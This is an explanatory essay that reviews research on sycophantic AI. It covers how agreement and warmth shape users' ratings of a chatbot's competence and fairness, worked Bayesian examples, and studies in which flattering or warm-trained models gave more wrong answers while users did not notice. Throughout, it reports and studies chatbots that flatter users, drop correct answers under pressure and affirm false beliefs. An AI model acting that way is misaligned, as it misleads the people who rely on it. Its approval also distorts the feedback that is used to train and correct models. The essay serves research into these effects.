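The warm style raised the warmth rating from 4.49 to 5.41 but had almost no effect on two trust scales, moving one up by 0.03 points and the other down by 0.07. Yazan and colleagues call the second scale "competent trust", but "moral trust" would be a better name, because its three items cover whether the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest and has integrity. Praise and emojis therefore made the assistant seem kinder but not noticeably more honest. This doesn't show that warmth has no effect on competence ratings.

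Of the people who had first approved the experts' recommendation, 57% rejected it after talking to the assistant. The share ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions, with no significant differences. The scenario had no correct answer, so these numbers measure the assistant's influence but not how well people decided.

Confidence in the experts fell by 11.5 points out of 100 after a conversation with the neutral assistant that used no personal analogies, but by only 4.0 points when that assistant was warm, so warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive. When the assistant used personal analogies, confidence fell slightly more with the warm version than with the neutral one (8.2 points against 4.4), though that difference could be chance. The assistant's style could therefore change what people thought of the experts without changing their trust in the assistant or their final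 decision.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth may increase acceptance mainly when people are uncertain, and that uncertainty mattered little in a fictional city where a bad decision had no consequences for them. That would explain why the flood scenario and the quiz gave different results, but the quiz result could also have been a fluke.

### Looking for compensation

None of these five studies shows compensation, in which people who see an AI as higher on one trait rate it lower on the other. Kadambi and colleagues' experiment was well suited to detecting it, because each person met all nine versions in turn and could compare them, but warmth and competence still raised each other's ratings. However, people did not see the versions side by side, which would have been closer to the experiments that produced compensation between people or groups.

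A few differences do point towards compensation. The chatbot's warmth rating fell by 0.25 points when its competence was raised from medium to maximal, and its competence rating fell by 0.25 points when its affective empathy was maximal, but neither drop was significant. Cox and colleagues' chatbot seemed 0.49 points warmer and 0.29 points less competent when its thinking was emotional than when it was about expertise. That isn't compensation, because the researchers had designed each version to show a different strength.

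Yazan and colleagues suggest that their neutral assistant persuaded people best because it seemed cold but competent. The neutral version without personal analogies had the highest "competent trust" (5.09, against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others), but the differences weren't significant and the scale doesn't measure ability. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the warm assistant that used personal analogies, which was nearly as persuasive.

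If friendliness has little effect on how competent an AI seems, it can't explain why people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments judged an approving AI as more capable. In their live chats, approval raised moral trust by 0.45 points and performance trust by 0.43. Moral trust isn't quite the same as warmth, but if it carried over to performance trust at the ratio of 0.14 found across Kadambi and colleagues' full range of warmth, its rise would add only about 0.06 points. Even the higher ratio of 0.25, from the step between minimal and medium warmth, would add only 0.11. Most of the gain must have come from something other than warmth, and the obvious candidate is the approval itself.

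## Agreement taken as a sign of ability and fairness

An AI that agrees with people may seem more capable to them because they take agreement as evidence of ability. This is the main alternative to a halo effect. People who think they are right have reason to believe that anyone who agrees with them is right too, and a source that is often right is capable. They could find a chatbot cold, take no pleasure in its agreement and still rate it as more capable than one that disagreed.

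Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, worked out this argument for the news. They consider a reader who doesn't know how good a news source is and who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This reader will think more highly of the source when its reports match what they already expected, whether or not they enjoy being agreed with. News firms that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off.

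The same could happen with chatbots. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* traces their agreeableness partly to training on human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies shape the model's responses. If those people reason like the news reader, they will rate agreeable replies higher because they seem correct, and training will produce more agreement even if nobody wanted flattery.

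### A worked example

Suppose the woman with the café plan is 80% sure that her street gets enough passing trade to support a café. She asks a chatbot she has never used before. She thinks it is equally likely to be reliable, answering such questions correctly 90% of the time, or unreliable, answering them correctly 50% of the time.

A reliable chatbot will agree with her if both of them are right or both of them are wrong:

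0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An unreliable chatbot will agree with her half the time, whatever she thinks. If the chatbot agrees, the probability that it is reliable becomes:

0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60

If it disagrees, the probability becomes:

0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34

So agreement raises her estimate from 50% to about 60%, and disagreement lowers it to about 34%, even though she hasn't checked any facts about the street. Disagreement has the larger effect because she expected the chatbot to agree with her 62% of the time, which makes disagreement more surprising. Even a perfectly calm user would therefore penalise disagreement more than she would reward agreement.

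The inference depends on how sure she was to begin with.

| How sure she is | Chance it is reliable if it agrees | Chance it is reliable if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

If she has no idea whether the street is busy enough, she can't judge the chatbot's reliability from its answer, but if she is nearly certain, disagreement should greatly lower her estimate of its reliability. This inference also depends on how well her confidence matches her accuracy. Someone who feels 95% sure but is right 60% of the time should be using the second row of the table, and will judge a chatbot that disagrees much too harshly.

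The same calculation works for fairness. Suppose an AI is either fair, and reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, or slanted, and always argues for the same side of a debate. If the user can't tell in advance which side that is, a slanted AI has a 50% chance of agreeing with her, just as the unreliable one did. Agreement raises the probability that the AI is fair to 60%, and disagreement lowers it to 34%. She can therefore decide that an AI is biased against her view without being annoyed with it.

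### An AI that agrees with everyone

So far the example leaves out the possibility that the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she said. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a chatbot is likely to say yes whether you ask if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used simulated users who had political personas but did not state their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the users' initial views in 60–90% of conversations.

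Suppose the woman now thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be reliable, unreliable or a yes-man that always agrees. The probability that it is reliable starts at 33%. If it agrees with her, the probability stays almost the same:

0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33

If it disagrees, the probability is slightly higher:

0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5 + 0) ≈ 0.34

Agreement no longer counts in the chatbot's favour. Disagreement still suggests that the chatbot has made a mistake, but it also shows that the chatbot isn't a yes-man, and here the two effects nearly cancel out.

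Most users are probably less suspicious than this. If she put only a 10% chance on the chatbot being a yes-man and split the rest evenly, she would start out 45% confident that it is reliable. Her confidence would rise to 51% if it agreed with her and fall to 34% if it disagreed. People who have barely considered that an AI might be trying to please them will keep giving it credit for agreeing.

Suspicion matters more as a conversation continues. A chatbot might agree with a user on five unrelated questions when she was 80% sure of her answer to each. If she has never considered that it might be a yes-man, she should now be 88% sure that it is reliable. If she started by treating a yes-man as one of three equally likely possibilities, she should be only 18% sure that it is reliable and 80% sure that it is a yes-man. But if it agreed four times and disagreed once, she should be 71% sure that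 it is reliable. A sycophantic AI that occasionally disagreed would therefore be much harder to detect.

Even a user who suspects the chatbot is a yes-man can be misled about whether the street has enough passing trade. When the chatbot agrees that it does, her confidence should rise from 80% to 90% if she hasn't considered that it might be a yes-man, and to 86% if she started out thinking the three kinds of chatbot, including the yes-man, were equally likely. Her confidence still rises in the second case because a reliable chatbot might also have agreed.

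*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the problem over a whole conversation. Its simulated user reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so it tries to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is and what is true at the same time. The paper finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still make this user more likely, on average, to slide into delusion, so a user doesn't have to be gullible to take agreement as evidence.

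### Judging advisors without knowing the answers

The example shows what people could reasonably infer, but they may not reason this way. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) tested whether they do, using a task that few people have strong feelings about. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the box with more dots and said how sure they were. A virtual advisor, made up of a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave its opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time.

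In their second experiment, 46 people each worked with four advisors. Two were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Within each pair, one advisor agreed with the participant's first answer on 80% of trials and the other on 60%.

The most useful comparison is between two of these four advisors, one accurate but often disagreeing and the other inaccurate but usually agreeing. They agreed equally often with participants who were right. When a participant was wrong, the accurate advisor agreed about one time in six and the inaccurate one about five times in six. The inaccurate advisor is therefore a reasonable model of a sycophant.

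Half of the participants heard a beep whenever their final answer was wrong, and they trusted the accurate advisors more than the inaccurate ones. The other half got no feedback. Their trust ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect. The result was similar when Pescetelli and Yeung used only the question about each advisor's accuracy, so people who couldn't check the answers took agreement as a sign of accuracy.

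A halo effect seems unlikely to explain much of this, because being told you were right about some dots is only a mild compliment and the researchers randomly assigned the faces and voices. Pescetelli and Yeung do raise the related possibility that participants who had to rate several qualities relied on the one they could see most easily.

Inferring accuracy from agreement can't fully explain the results either. Participants who heard the beeps also trusted agreeing advisors more, although they could judge each advisor's accuracy without relying on agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give more weight to evidence that confirms what they think. Agreement had a much smaller effect than accuracy in this group, but the effect suggests that people like agreement apart from its value as a sign of accuracy.

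Without feedback, participants changed their confidence somewhat more in response to accurate advisors, although the effect was only borderline significant. They seem to have picked up something about accuracy that their ratings didn't reflect.

Feedback also affects how much people rely on chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the correct AI 67% of the time and on the incorrect one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two AIs were equally persuasive.

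Agreement could hardly have helped these participants tell the two AIs apart. Students in a pretest got only 47% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing, and agreement with a guess is not evidence of an AI's ability. People need feedback or some knowledge of their own to judge that ability, and users who ask an AI for advice often have neither.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news similarly predicts that outlets will slant their reporting less when customers get independent evidence of what is true. By the same reasoning, users should be less inclined to reward a chatbot's agreement when they ask it to fix code, which they can test by running it, than when they ask who was to blame for an argument.

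### Politics and perceived bias

People often have strong opinions on political questions, and the answers are hard to check, so agreement should matter a lot there. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues studied such questions in three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to interact with them more.

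In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their views on gun control before and after a short conversation. They discussed gun control with a sycophantic, disagreeable or unprompted version of GPT-4o, while a control group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

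Participants may have been right to call the disagreeable chatbot biased, depending on what it did. According to the preprint, it challenged people's beliefs. An AI that opposes whatever the user believes is one-sided, so on this description their judgment had good grounds. Hedrih describes the instruction more gently, as one to question those beliefs and open people up to other perspectives. An AI that does this may be fairer than the user.

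People called only the disagreeable AI biased, although they had equally good grounds for saying this of the sycophantic one, which took their side whatever it was. Taking agreement as a sign of fairness explains this if they didn't consider that the AI might agree with anyone. Someone who believes that the facts support gun control will expect a fair source to present mostly facts that support it, so a one-sided selection will look like good reporting.

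A halo effect would produce the same ratings, since people who enjoyed a conversation might also judge the chatbot to be fair. The third experiment could help separate the two explanations because it split both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. It involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini).

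The facts the chatbots gave changed people's attitudes. According to Tech Policy Press, participants had more extreme views after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This suggests that feeling validated isn't enough to change what people believe. The preprint's summary doesn't say whether facts or validation made the sycophantic chatbot seem unbiased. If people thought it was fair because it gave them facts that fitted their expectations, this would support the inference. A halo would be more likely if they thought it was fair because it praised their outlook without offering any facts.

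The changes in attitude were small. Compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28. The unprompted GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. People therefore moved slightly towards the disagreeable chatbot's position even though they considered it highly biased, so rating a chatbot as biased does not mean ignoring its arguments.

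People also mistake an AI's approval for fairness in personal matters. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering AI as fair and honest, and that it had stronger effects on those who considered it objective. But the researchers did not randomly assign how objective people thought the AI was. Participants already convinced they were in the right may have been more likely both to call an approving AI objective and to take its advice.

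### An AI that presents both sides

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, made a comparison that can distinguish a reward for agreement from a penalty for disagreement. They had 83 students discuss with a GPT-3.5 chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. A reinforcing version agreed with every argument the student made and added another in support, an opposing version disagreed and gave a counterargument, and a balanced version offered one argument on each side.

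Students rated their trust in the chatbot on a 7-point scale.

| Chatbot | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 |
| Reinforcing | 5.17 |
| Opposing | 4.56 |

The chatbot that opposed the students scored significantly lower than each of the other two, about 0.9 points below the balanced one. The gap between the balanced chatbot and the reinforcing one, which agreed with the students, is small enough to be chance in a study of this size.

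The worked example predicts that the penalty for disagreement will exceed the reward for agreement. It doesn't predict that the reward will disappear, but it doesn't include a balanced chatbot. A balanced chatbot gives arguments on both sides, which shows users directly that it isn't slanted, so they don't have to infer this from whether it agrees with them.

The questionnaire probably also raised the balanced chatbot's score, because it measured whether the advice seemed objective, with no hidden agenda, as well as whether it seemed credible. The balanced chatbot was more objective than the others, so its high score needs no special explanation. Song and colleagues averaged all the items, so the score doesn't show how competent the chatbot seemed.

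The students' comments suggest that they separated the two qualities. Of the 14 who said the opposing chatbot had helped them prepare for a discussion, eight praised its logic and good reasoning. Students who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot more often called it friendly and knowledgeable. A strong horn effect would have made the opposing chatbot seem worse in every way because it disagreed, so we would expect less praise for its reasoning. However, these comments come from a handful of people and don't show how the whole group would have rated the chatbot's competence.

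Some students also had a reason to distrust the opposing chatbot that was unrelated to their own opinion. It had to oppose whatever they said, so it switched sides if they changed their minds. Two students complained that it was inconsistent, and one of them thought it unreliable because it had adopted her opinion when she questioned it. Three others found it pushy or rigid. The reinforcing chatbot would also have switched sides if a student did, but students who kept the same position couldn't see that.

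Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, but it had the most influence. After talking to it, 59% changed their stance, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the reinforcing one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant, and part of the gap is unavoidable, as in Eder and colleagues' experiment.

Song and colleagues collected the trust ratings after each student had also debated the topic for about ten minutes with a member of the research team, who disagreed with every student. This may have affected how students remembered the chatbot. The topic was also fairly abstract, and the researchers doubt that the results extend to questions of religion or political identity.

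### Tests that could separate inference from a halo

If agreement creates a halo, it should also raise ratings of unrelated abilities. For example, someone might expect a chatbot that agrees with him about gun control to be better at translating a menu, though the agreement gives him little reason to. He could still argue that a model that is right about one thing is probably well made and so good at others. A stricter test would therefore have users rate how pleasant the chatbot's voice is, much as Nisbett and Wilson had people rate the lecturer's looks. Nobody appears to have run this test with a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with its users.

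There is better evidence on whether people give agreement more weight when they are more certain. In their third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave 50 people three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with them equally often overall. One agreed mostly when the participant was confident, another mostly when the participant was unsure, and the third regardless of confidence. If people take agreement as evidence of ability, they should trust the first advisor most, because agreement means more when they are probably right. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude from their experiments as a whole that people do use their own confidence to judge how reliable an advisor is.

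The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Eder and colleagues, who found that the more strongly people supported a proposal, the more competent they found an AI that argued for it. That fits the idea that people infer ability from agreement, but strong support isn't the same as certainty. People who care deeply about a subject may also be more pleased when an AI agrees with them, and so more prone to a halo effect. Researchers could separate certainty from caring by using facts that people are sure of but don't care about, such as the capital of a distant country. If people infer ability from agreement, they should still rate an AI that contradicts them on these facts as less competent.

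The inference from agreement to ability and fairness should disappear when users have no opinion for the AI to agree with. A halo that comes from the pleasure of being agreed with would disappear too, so a test can separate the two explanations only if the AI still flatters users in some other way. For example, it could compliment their questions while taking a side on an issue they have never thought about. If the compliments still raised its competence rating, the inference could not be responsible.

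No study has tested this directly. Only four of Song and colleagues' students started without a clear stance, too few to analyse. Cox and colleagues' study comes closest, because its chatbot made suggestions without taking a side for or against the user. The chatbot's kind words did not clearly raise its competence rating, which is consistent with the idea that agreement matters because of what it appears to reveal about the AI.

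## High ratings for less accurate AI

A chatbot that gives in to its users will repeat their mistakes. If people take agreement as a sign of ability, they may not rate the chatbot lower for this, and could even rate it above one that corrects them. To show that this happens, researchers need to measure both how often a chatbot is right and how capable people think it is. Most studies measure only one, or measure the two in different tasks.

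### Four versions of one model

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the objective version to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version had to start with agreement and raise any concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version had to back down whenever the user objected and never say that the user was wrong. The default version had no extra instructions.

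They began with tests that involved no human participants.

| Version | General knowledge | Correct after repeated pressure | Sided with both people in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The general knowledge questions did not include a user's opinion. In the pressure test, a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. The last test described the same conflict twice, once from each person's side, and measured how often the model told both people they were not in the wrong.

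All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge, but the sycophantic instructions made the model abandon correct answers when a user objected. The 8.7% figure is a worst case, because the model had to back down and the user kept pressing it. When a user asked only once whether the model was sure, the strongly sycophantic version switched to a wrong answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the objective version.

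Two hundred people in the United States then each discussed three questions with one of the versions: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. After each conversation, participants rated on 5-point scales how respectfully the AI had treated their view, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were.

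The objective version received the worst ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. Its respect and satisfaction ratings were significantly lower than those of all three other versions, but for trust Naveed and Fain report a significant gap only with the default.

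Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings, perhaps because the default was already so agreeable. It sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, while a model that ignored those opinions would average about 50%. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the default's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the sycophantic versions' feedback did. The default's satisfaction score was also close to the top of the scale. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a gain of a fifth of a point.

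These ratings don't show that people prefer inaccurate AI, because the participants never saw the inaccuracy. No answer about the four-day week is known to be correct, and the pressure test was a separate exercise with different questions. Naveed and Fain also say that their results don't show whether users would prefer less accurate answers.

Participants didn't rate the AI's competence. The closest question was about trust in its information and reasoning, and someone could have given a low answer because the AI seemed biased or because it annoyed them. The AI's instructions also changed both its tone and its stance. The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but also to be brief, skip unnecessary praise and point out flaws even when nobody had asked. Participants could therefore have rated it low because of its manner, its disagreement or both.

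A second study gives some reason to doubt that the objective version was more useful. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revise them with feedback from one of the versions. People added about 15 words after feedback from the objective version and 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. But when a language model graded the final emails, their quality did not differ significantly between versions. Writing these emails involves few facts to get wrong, so an AI that keeps to correct answers has little advantage.

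### Training a model to be warmer

Predictably, a model makes more mistakes when its instructions put agreement above accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether a model trained only to sound warmer also makes more mistakes.

Researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

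According to the article's summary, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Most of the averages are near the bottom of that range or below it, so the larger figures presumably come from particular models and conditions. The increase depended on what else the user's message contained.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
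| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong answer the user believes | 11.0 |
| Question, wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are averages over all models and tasks. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task, so even 7.4 points is a large increase. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief.

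Retraining the models in any style could have caused the loss of accuracy. To check this, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on a knowledge test. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but this explained little of the increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

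The training taught models to validate users as well as to show empathy and use informal language. A model that has learned to tell people their views are reasonable may also tell them their wrong answers are right, so the result doesn't show that a friendly tone alone makes a model less accurate. Warm instructions without any training had a weaker and less consistent effect, though they could still lower accuracy when users stated wrong beliefs, by up to 14 points in one model.

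This experiment measured how much accuracy models lost when they were trained to be warmer. People rated how warm the replies seemed but not how capable the models were, so the results don't show whether users would overlook the extra mistakes. But the warm-trained models were less accurate than the originals, so anyone who took warmth as a sign of ability would judge the less accurate version to be more capable.

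People are unlikely to correct these high ratings through experience. If a chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong and its warmer version gets 27% wrong, someone would have to check more than 500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why users miss the mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured performance and opinions in the same task. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two programs each to fix, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. Each program trained a model to make predictions, such as whether someone had a high income, and contained four planted errors.

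Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model identified the student's misunderstanding and passed it on to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas whether or not they were correct. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misunderstanding.

The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the improvement they got by fixing all four errors). Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on both to a similar extent, but with the sycophantic one they spent much more of their time following bad advice.

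Their ratings did not reflect this. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, with no significant differences. In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they hadn't noticed any difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven described a difference related to sycophancy.

The study was designed to detect differences of around 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller differences in these ratings. Students did rate the less sycophantic chatbot significantly higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged when using it and believed that their program had improved more. So they had some sense that this session had gone better, but they didn't clearly credit the chatbot with being more helpful or reliable.

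One reason is that a sycophantic chatbot makes its extra mistakes when it agrees with a user's misconception, which is when the user has least reason to check its answer. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their chatbots when questions contained no misconception, and both did about equally well on a general test of computer science. A student who tried the sycophantic chatbot with ordinary questions would have found it capable.

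The students also lacked the knowledge to judge its advice. One said that people who know the field well can easily spot wrong information, but reported not really being able to do so here. Another spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to work and explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". The woman with the café plan would have the same difficulty.

The students could run their code and see how well it performed, but this feedback helped less than we might expect from earlier experiments, in which people relied on an AI less when they learned that its answers were wrong. From a poor score, the students could tell that the program still had problems, but not whether the chatbot had given bad advice, they had misapplied good advice or the task was hard. One student blamed the poor result on having asked the sycophantic chatbot irrelevant questions. Another thought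 it had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked it for any.

Correcting a user could even make a chatbot seem worse. One student was sure that a program was not overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data too closely. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted that the program was overfitting. The student was judging the chatbot's ability by whether it agreed with them.

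The sycophantic chatbot did less harm to the task beliefs of students who used chatbots often, but these students were no more likely than others to notice the sycophancy. Perhaps they had picked up useful habits, such as asking for alternatives, without being able to say what was wrong with the replies.

Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot got low ratings, but Bo and colleagues' corrective one did not. The samples and tasks were different, and people are probably less likely to take offence when debugging a program than when discussing their political views. The chatbots' manner may also have mattered. In Bo and colleagues' illustration of their design, the less sycophantic chatbot says "Great idea" before it corrects the student, while Naveed and Fain told theirs to leave out unnecessary praise. If manner explains the difference in ratings, an AI could correct people without losing their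 approval.

Testing this would require varying content and tone separately and measuring how well people perform. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are running such an experiment. They distinguish between an AI that shifts its answer toward the user's beliefs and one that only flatters or reassures. They plan to measure both the quality of people's decisions and how far their opinions shift.

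### Choosing an AI for how it feels

People can prefer an AI without misjudging its ability. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 Americans described a personal situation and discussed it with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, for three turns each. The AIs were labelled only as models A, B and C. Participants then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

People chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that one of the other two got about 25% of the choices and the other about 20%. The result did not depend on the topic or on which AI people had tried first. Comparing its replies side by side with more balanced ones did not put most people off the sycophantic AI, at least after three turns.

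People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say theirs was the easiest to talk to, but not significantly more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people chose sycophantic AI because they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice. The first claim is well supported, but the second is true only in the sense that citing useful advice didn't distinguish the three groups. If the same share of each group gave useful advice as a reason, then more than half of the people who gave that reason chose the sycophantic AI, which had the most supporters. Many people may have thought it both understanding and useful.

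The same team's other experiments also had mixed results. After one conversation, people rated the sycophantic and neutral AIs about equally on practical advice. In the three-week study, however, people with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, and they had stronger intentions to act on its advice. "Helpful" could just mean that they felt better afterwards. But that study used topics where approval could do harm, so a stronger intention to follow approving advice is a risk even if it comes from feeling understood.

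People can prefer sycophantic AI without thinking it is more capable, just as someone might choose to talk to a sympathetic friend after a bad day while knowing that a blunter friend gives better advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants did judge an approving AI as more capable than a disapproving one, but a study that only records which AI people choose can't show how competent they think it is.

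The choices also differ from what people say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expect of AI. These findings may be consistent, since people who think they are right may take agreement for truthfulness.

### When ratings become training data

Companies use people's judgements of AI replies to train new models, so mistakes in those judgements can change how the models behave. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they think is better. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

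Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreeable replies in 15,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as how truthful and empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

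probability that people prefer reply A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A shows more of a feature than reply B, −1 if it shows less and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is that feature's weight. The function σ converts the total into a probability, which is 50% when the total is zero.

Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred, but even a strong predictor shifted the probability by only about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. People also tended to prefer truthful replies. When a user is mistaken, a reply can't both be fully truthful and match the user's belief. If the two features had equal weights, people would prefer the truthful reply to the agreeable one about half the time, all else being equal.

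Such a small bias can still matter, because training repeatedly pushes a model towards whatever scores higher. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the preference model Anthropic used for its chatbot Claude 2. As they selected replies more strongly for high scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. However, the selected replies were less truthful than those selected using the same preference model when it was prompted to favour truth.

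More recent work has weakened the claim that raters simply like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a language model to grade both the replies and the users' claims in three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues studied. For each collection, they subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one.

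| Collection | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had the facts right than when the user made an invalid moral claim, which looks more like a preference for correct replies than for flattery.

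In Chatbot Arena, unlike in the other collections, voters favoured agreement most strongly when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. These voters were members of the public comparing replies to their own questions, while Anthropic's raters were paid workers playing the part of the user and Community Alignment's were annotators in five countries. Rehani and colleagues suggested that people may notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them, and the pattern fits that suggestion. But the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

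Even sensible ratings could teach a model to be sycophantic. If users are usually right, the agreeable reply will usually be the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could therefore learn to associate agreement itself with reward. It would then also agree with users who are wrong.

Replacing human raters with an AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge. When the judge's criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the criteria played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result may not be typical.

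The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer because it was correct or because it agreed with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of users makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points in 14 models.

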